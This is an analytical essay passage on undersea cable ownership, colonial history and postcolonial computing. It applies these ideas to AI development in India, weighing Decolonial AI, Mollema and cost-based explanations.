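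Dwayne Winseck, a communications scholar, disputes the idea that American companies control the internet's infrastructure. In *The Geopolitical Economy of the Global Internet Infrastructure* (2017), he accepts that they dominate popular services such as search and social media, but argues that ownership of cables, data centres and the exchange points where networks meet was shifting towards the European Union and the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). He repeated the argument in *Internet Infrastructure and the Persistent Myth of U.S. Hegemony* (2019). If he is right, critics are wrong to infer from Facebook's popularity that American companies control the cables.

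Newer evidence seems to conflict. Sick examined ownership in 2025 and sides with Winseck, because a diverse group of companies owns the world's cables and more than a quarter of cables have at least two owners. But he also finds that Google and Facebook are driving the recent expansion. Porcellacchia and colleagues estimate that about 70 percent of global data flows now cross at least one cable with an American owner, up from less than 20 percent in the early 1990s, and that 20 to 30 percent cross at least one with a Chinese owner.

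Most of the conflict comes from what each study counts. If a message from Nairobi to São Paulo crosses three equally valuable cables, and an American company owns a tenth of one, the whole message counts towards the 70 percent, although the company owns only a thirtieth of the cables' total value. American companies could therefore have a stake in the routes of most traffic while owning a much smaller share of the network. The economists use their figure mainly to measure exposure to surveillance. A small stake might be enough for surveillance, since an owner can intercept what passes through its cable, but the figure is a poor measure of who collects the profits.

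Winseck's finding is therefore compatible with a good deal of American power, and it may be out of date, since the tech companies have been building quickly. It is also less reassuring for the Global South than it might seem, because the BRICS group includes China, whose companies can dominate a small country's connections just as American ones can. Waterworth will reach three BRICS countries, but a landing point in Brazil doesn't give Brazilians a share of the cable.

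The figures also don't fit a simple story of colonial inheritance. The United States never ruled most of the places that now depend on its cables. Its companies overtook Britain's after the Second World War, when British firms could no longer afford to replace their old systems, and pulled further ahead by adopting fibre optics quickly in the 1980s. Since 1900, firms from one rich country at a time, first Britain and then the United States, have carried much of the world's traffic. Philip could fairly call this a colonial pattern, but the United States gained its position largely through money and engineering.

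### Separating colonial inheritance from geography and cost

Economists have a standard way to ask how much traffic to expect between two places. In the model that Porcellacchia and colleagues use, the data that country *n* draws from country *j* is

$$x_{nj} = \eta \, Y_n \, B_j \, \kappa_{nj}^{-\rho} \, P_n^{\rho-1}$$

Here *Y* is the size of country *n*'s economy, *B* is how productive *j*'s knowledge is, and κ is the cost of reaching that knowledge, including the time workers lose to slow connections. *P* is the overall price *n* pays for knowledge from all countries, and η is the share of output spent on acquiring that knowledge. The economists estimate that ρ, which measures how readily firms switch between sources, lies between 2.5 and 3.5. If ρ is 3, doubling the cost of reaching a country cuts the data drawn from it to an eighth, all else equal.

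The formula has no term for empire, but a researcher could add one to test whether countries that once shared a ruler exchange more data, or have more direct cables between them, than size and cost predict. If Ghana had much better links to London than to its French-speaking neighbours, after allowing for distance and wealth, colonial history would be a natural explanation.

This test could miss some of the inheritance. Suppose that a colonial government put the only telegraph station on a coast in one town, that merchants moved there, and that the town is now rich. In a statistical model that adjusts for wealth, the town's wealth will seem to explain its many cables, and empire will seem to have had no effect. Without the adjustment, empire might seem to explain advantages that the town owed to a good harbour. Cost depends partly on history, so nobody can separate the two completely.

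Islands might offer a cleaner comparison. Telegraph signals faded over long distances, so Britain built relay stations on remote islands. Fibre-optic cables have amplifiers along the seabed, so they don't need those relay stops. If modern cables still land on those islands more often than on islands of similar size, position and population that never had a station, the old network must have influenced the new one.

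Countries have also built cables for political reasons. In the Spanish-American War of 1898 the United States cut Spain's cables to Cuba, and in the following years France, Germany and the United States greatly expanded their own networks, often where Britain already had plenty of capacity. Leasing British lines would presumably have been cheaper. Porcellacchia and colleagues find that since 1850 countries have built more cables when tensions rise, especially countries on bad terms with the dominant power. Countries can therefore escape inherited routes, but those that escaped Britain's network were rich, and several had empires of their own.

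Angola has managed it on a smaller scale. The Angolan company Angola Cables owns the South Atlantic Cable System, which has run from Angola to Brazil since 2018, along one of the busiest routes of the slave trade. A critic who judged cables by their routes would have to call it more colonial than Equiano. In The Conversation's *Undersea cables for Africa's internet retrace history and leave digital gaps*, the researcher Jess Auerbach Jahajeeah recalls that sending an email from Angola took several minutes in 2011, but that everybody was online by 2013. She credits the South Atlantic cable, but it opened five years after that, so an earlier line must have made the difference.

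## What the argument implies for AI development

Philip's essay is about the internet and appeared in 2021, the year before ChatGPT. In Loeb's account of the collection, the contributor who writes about AI is Sarah Roberts. Philip's UBC profile doesn't list AI among her subjects, and she does not appear to have made a public statement about AI or its risks. Vancouver Art Gallery's *Lectures and Talks* announced that she would introduce Safiya Noble, the author of *Algorithms of Oppression*, at a symposium on AI, but introducing a speaker doesn't imply agreement with her. Any application of Philip's essay to AI is therefore the interpreter's own inference.

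Postcolonial computing, the approach Philip developed with colleagues, has a firmer connection to AI development because it can be used to examine any kind of technology project. Others have already applied it to AI. In March 2025, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the media scholar Beth Coleman gave the UBC Public Humanities Hub lecture *The Politics of Freedom* at Philip's university. Its subtitle included both "postcolonial computing" and generative AI.

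### The four shifts of postcolonial computing

*Postcolonial Computing* (Irani, Vertesi and colleagues, 2010), which Philip co-wrote with four others, addresses designers who make technology for poorer countries. Using a case for each, it argues that designers should think differently about culture, development, economic relations and knowledge, rather than offering tips on designing for foreigners. It holds that colonial history shapes Sweden as well as Kenya, and that a design method from California is as local as any other.

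The case about culture comes from a corporate internship. A company was developing sensors to help old people stay in their own homes, and it hoped to sell them in Brazil, Russia, India and China. It had little money for travel, so it sent one of the authors to study immigrants in an American town instead. The families there called themselves American in some situations and foreign in others. Irani and colleagues conclude that people produce culture as they live and that a new technology can change it. They reject the idea that culture is a fixed set of traits belonging to each nation's people.

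Irani and colleagues see development as a programme with a history, in which organizations from rich countries decide what poor people lack and then supply it. They describe an American health charity that wanted to sell water filters to poor Indians. An Indian design firm drove hundreds of kilometres looking for households to test the filters and found few that matched the charity's picture of poverty. "Where is the poverty?!" one designer cried. Many villagers were content with their water, or even proud of it. Those who complained of illness mostly blamed too much fluoride, which the filters couldn't remove. The charity chose not to work on fluoride because cheap filters against bacteria already existed for richer markets, while a new filter would have needed more research. Local activists were campaigning for a public solution.

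One example of uneven economic relations is Unitron, a Brazilian company that copied Apple's Macintosh by reverse-engineering it. Brazil was then rewarding firms that designed and made computers locally. Apple had no legal protection for the Macintosh there, but it pressed the government and other businesses until work that had seemed patriotic came to look like piracy. Philip had written about the same problem in her article on the "pirate function".

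In the last case, some Yolngu people in northern Australia were planning to teach university classes by video from their homelands. A researcher suggested that one teacher discuss a traditional story, the Turtle dreaming, on camera with her brother. The teacher replied that she had no authority to tell it where she was, on her grandmother's land. She could tell it at her home settlement, but the connection there was poor. The right to share this knowledge depended on kinship and place, whereas designers tend to assume that knowledge stays the same wherever they move it.

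### One Laptop per Child

*Postcolonial Computing* (Philip, Irani and Dourish, 2012) opens with a famous project in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed a cheap, rugged laptop for the world's poorest children and planned to sell it to governments. Many governments withdrew because they found it too expensive or too risky. The project then turned to donors in rich countries, who could buy one laptop for themselves and another for a child.

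A thirty-second advertisement showed Asian and African children doing manual labour and an African boy firing an automatic weapon, while a narrator said that kids learn fast. It then cut to African boys in collared shirts, absorbed in their laptops. Philip and colleagues object that the advertisement reduces many different situations to a child's lack of a computer. They ask why the children are working, whether the boy might be involved in a conflict over water, and what labour conditions made the laptop so cheap. They print a photograph of two girls using the laptop next to a photograph of the women who assembled it. Irani and colleagues add that the small keys and bright colours suit a single child, although a family or a village might have preferred to own the laptop together.

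These are good questions, but neither article measures what children learned from the laptops. If they had learned a great deal, the project would have been worth defending, even though the advertisement was condescending.

### Applying the shifts to AI in India

India in 2025 and 2026 is a good case for applying the four shifts to AI. This application is an inference from the 2010 article, and Philip has not argued for it.

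In the second half of 2025 the phone company Airtel gave its Indian customers a free year of Perplexity's paid search assistant, Google made a paid Gemini plan free to customers of Airtel's rival Jio, and OpenAI offered Indians a free year of its cheaper ChatGPT subscription. The comparison with the water filter fits these offers better than the charge of a reduced service for the poor. The companies already had the products and were looking for people to use them, and people in rich countries pay for the same products, whereas Free Basics gave people only a handful of approved sites. A chatbot that gives sound medical advice would help a lot in a village without a doctor, but it could also make sending a doctor seem less urgent to the officials who ought to do so.

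Some plans for AI in India start from a public aim rather than a product. Digital Watch's *Harnessing Collective AI for India's Social and Economic Development* (2026) summarizes a panel at which a Professor Seth argued that AI should coordinate whole populations during floods or tax filing, instead of answering one person's question at a time. Better coordination could save lives, but the harm from a flood also depends on where a city allowed people to build and who could afford to live on higher ground. Irani and colleagues warn that development projects often treat such political questions as technical ones.

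The shift about economic relations applies most directly to compute, the processing power that models need. The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission subsidizes access to chips for Indian researchers and start-ups, but the most advanced chips still come from foreign companies, above all Nvidia in the United States. Sabelo Mhlambi, a fellow at Stanford, argues that reliance on American firms' products and infrastructure leaves people in the Global South with little control over their own futures, and that AI makes this worse.

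A dispute like Unitron's could also arise in AI. An Indian team might train a small model on the answers of a large American one, a technique called distillation. The American company could call this theft, though it will have trained its own model on text by millions of people, including Indians, most of whom it never asked. University of Colorado Boulder's *Conversations around the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) quotes Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath, who calls AI a kind of "digital colonialism" partly because companies take data without consent. The two cases differ legally, since a team that distils a model may be breaking terms it agreed to. But companies write those terms, and the people whose text they collected had no chance to set conditions on its use.

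For Indian-language models, the argument about culture implies that a person's language is a poor guide to who they are. Someone in Chennai may speak Tamil at home and English at work, and mix the two in messages to friends. A developer who builds one model for "Tamil users" and another for "English users" may serve her badly with both. Language also affects price, because models process text in pieces called tokens and developers usually pay by the token. If a sentence came to 20 tokens in English and 50 in Tamil, a Tamil service would cost its developer two and a half times as much to run. Engineers can cause this gap without any dislike of Tamil, simply by designing the tokens mainly around English text.

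Data labelling, in which people mark up examples for a model to learn from, raises the question of whose knowledge counts. Imagine that labellers sort photographs of plants into food and weeds, and that a share *p* of them know a certain wild green as food. The company shows each photograph to three labellers and keeps the majority's answer. The chance that it records the plant as food is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

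If *p* is 30 percent, the majority labels the plant as food only about 22 percent of the time. With five labellers the figure falls to about 16 percent, so the company loses more of this knowledge when it checks its labels more carefully. A majority vote can't distinguish a mistake from something that few people know, though companies have a good reason to use one, because a labeller who disagrees with everyone else has often just made a mistake.

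Philip and colleagues discussed low pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people label images and clean up data for pennies a task. Amazon treated these workers as contractors, so they had no right to a minimum wage, and most made a few dollars an hour. Technology journalists excused the low pay by assuming that the workers who needed the money lived in poor countries. But a survey that Philip and colleagues cited found that 15 percent of workers at least sometimes relied on the site to make ends meet, and that more of these people lived in the United States than elsewhere. The low pay was therefore not just a matter of rich countries using poor ones.

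### Decolonial AI

The best-known attempt to apply such ideas to AI is *Decolonial AI* (2020) by Mohamed, Png and Isaac, two of whom worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The three cite both articles on postcolonial computing, and take from the second the idea of offering tactics rather than a final solution. They look for "coloniality", the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, in automated decisions, data labelling, the testing of new systems, international rule-making and aid projects.

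On testing, they accuse companies of "ethics dumping", which means doing abroad what the law or public opinion would prevent at home. Their main example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017. They write that it chose these countries partly for their weaker data protection laws, and meant to use the tools later in the United States and Britain. The dates fit this account for Nigeria but not for Kenya, which voted after both the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first election, so the work there can't have been a test for either.

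Mohamed and colleagues also question how researchers think about AI safety by asking who gets to decide what a system should do. Engineers often describe the problem as a gap between what they want a system to do and what it does. But a system could follow its developer's wishes perfectly and still treat people in Nairobi badly, so the engineers' definition is incomplete. The technical problem would remain even with the right people in charge, because a community can't govern a system that nobody knows how to control.

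Their remedies are fairly moderate. They want engineers to examine their own assumptions as part of technical work and to learn from the people their systems affect. In one case they cite, users exposed faults in a tool that scored comments for toxicity, and its developers documented improvements in later releases. They even suggest that AI could help undo colonial patterns, for instance by revealing bias in medical care.

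In *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, Mollema (2024) asks for much more and gives three reasons for decolonizing AI. First, AI strengthens the companies and states that already dominate the digital economy. Second, the mines and data centres it relies on damage the environment of poorer countries, while richer ones take most of the gains. Third, it presents Western knowledge as universal, a charge that Muldoon and Wu (2023) also make. "Disenclosure", a term he takes from the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe, means removing the barriers that colonial rule put up between people, on the land and in their minds.

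Mollema dismisses attempts to correct bias as "technological band-aids", because he thinks AI trained on a racist past is bound to reproduce racism. This is too strong, since developers can change a great deal about how a model behaves by training it further, and the toxicity tool improved after users complained. He is more convincing when he says that such corrections do nothing about the mines. A company could also remove slurs from a chatbot's answers without paying its labellers more.

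The colonial comparison has since reached a wider public. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* reported that a growing number of scholars saw AI repeating the history of European colonialism, with its seizure of land, extraction of resources and exploitation of people. Its author, Karen Hao, later published the bestseller *Empire of AI* and spoke at an event covered in the University of Virginia's *Where the 'Empire of AI' is Leading Us*. Mwema, Arden and colleagues (2025) come closest to Philip's own subject in *Cosmology of Internet Infrastructure*, which starts with undersea cables and goes on to AI in Africa.

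Mohamed and colleagues are more careful than many who came after them. They concede that talk of a powerful centre and a weak periphery can reduce real lives to "the West and the rest", and they warn against grand histories of injustice and scholars who speak for the oppressed. They therefore recommend adding economic analysis and other kinds of history to the theory.

### Cost, China and governments at home

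Economics can explain much of the Indian case without reference to empire. India has hundreds of millions of smartphone users. If 100 million of them took a free year and 5 percent then paid 400 rupees a month, the company would earn 24 billion rupees a year. That revenue would be reason enough to give subscriptions away, and companies also offer free trials in rich countries. Developers also have far more text to train on in English than in Tamil, so their models would likely learn English better.

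But colonial history helps to explain the cost behind the developer's choice. India's higher courts and many of its universities work largely in English because of British rule, so much of what educated Indians have written is in English. One could check this by comparing the amount of online text in Gujarati and Thai, which have roughly similar numbers of speakers. Thailand was never a European colony, and its courts and universities work mainly in Thai. If Thai had much more text per speaker, colonial history would be one plausible reason. Thailand is also richer, and many Gujaratis write in Hindi, so the comparison would need to allow for both.

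China complicates any account that centres on Silicon Valley. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released strong open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines. Mohamed and colleagues quote a 2017 prediction by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that developing countries would become economic dependents of whichever country, China or the United States, supplied most of their AI software. Open weights make that less likely, because a supplier can't take back or raise the price of a copy that an Indian company already has. Some dependence would remain, since the supplier may not release its next model and the Indian company still needs chips to run the current one.

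Mollema can accommodate China only through his definitions. He counts China and Russia as part of the global North, along with oppressive elites inside poorer countries, and he finds "Souths" among marginalized people in rich ones. This handles the awkward cases but seriously weakens the theory. If "North" means whoever dominates, then the North dominates the South by definition, and no fact about China or India could count against that claim.

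The elites are still a serious concern, because a national AI programme can hurt people at home. Mohamed and colleagues list New Delhi's predictive policing system and Aadhaar, India's national identity scheme, among the projects that have raised human rights concerns. An Indian model on Indian-owned machines could do as much as any foreign model to serve the centralized Hindu nationalism that Bhat describes. It might also work best in the languages of people who already have influence.

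Philip and her co-authors largely anticipated this difficulty in 2012, when they discussed *jugaad*, an Indian word for improvising a solution from whatever is at hand. India's technology industry association had begun to promote jugaad as a national style of innovation. They refused to treat it as proof that Indians think differently from other people, and they rejected the idea that such alternative practices are nobler than Western ones. The same caution applies to "sovereign AI", a phrase governments use for AI under national control. The phrase doesn't specify which citizens will have a say in that control.

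The complaint that the colonial analogy predicts very little is harder to answer. Philip and colleagues admit that postcolonial computing is not a road map to equality or democracy, and call it "more mode than method". It can therefore help a developer ask better questions about two designs, but not choose between them. Mohamed and colleagues promise more, since they offer their theory as a source of foresight. Ethics dumping does give them a prediction that could turn out false, which is that companies will first try risky systems where the rules are weakest.

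One of Mohamed and colleagues' examples suggests that people's power to object matters more than whether they live in a former colony. Palantir, an American data company, tested predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval. Mohamed and colleagues argue that the burden fell mostly on African Americans, and they connect it to a long history of medical experiments on Black people in the United States. The historical connection is fair, but if the pattern covers both Kenya and New Orleans, what the places have in common is that the people there had little power to object. Before a launch, a company can check whether a country has a data protection law, a regulator with enough staff to enforce it and courts that hear complaints, without first deciding whether the word "colonial" applies.
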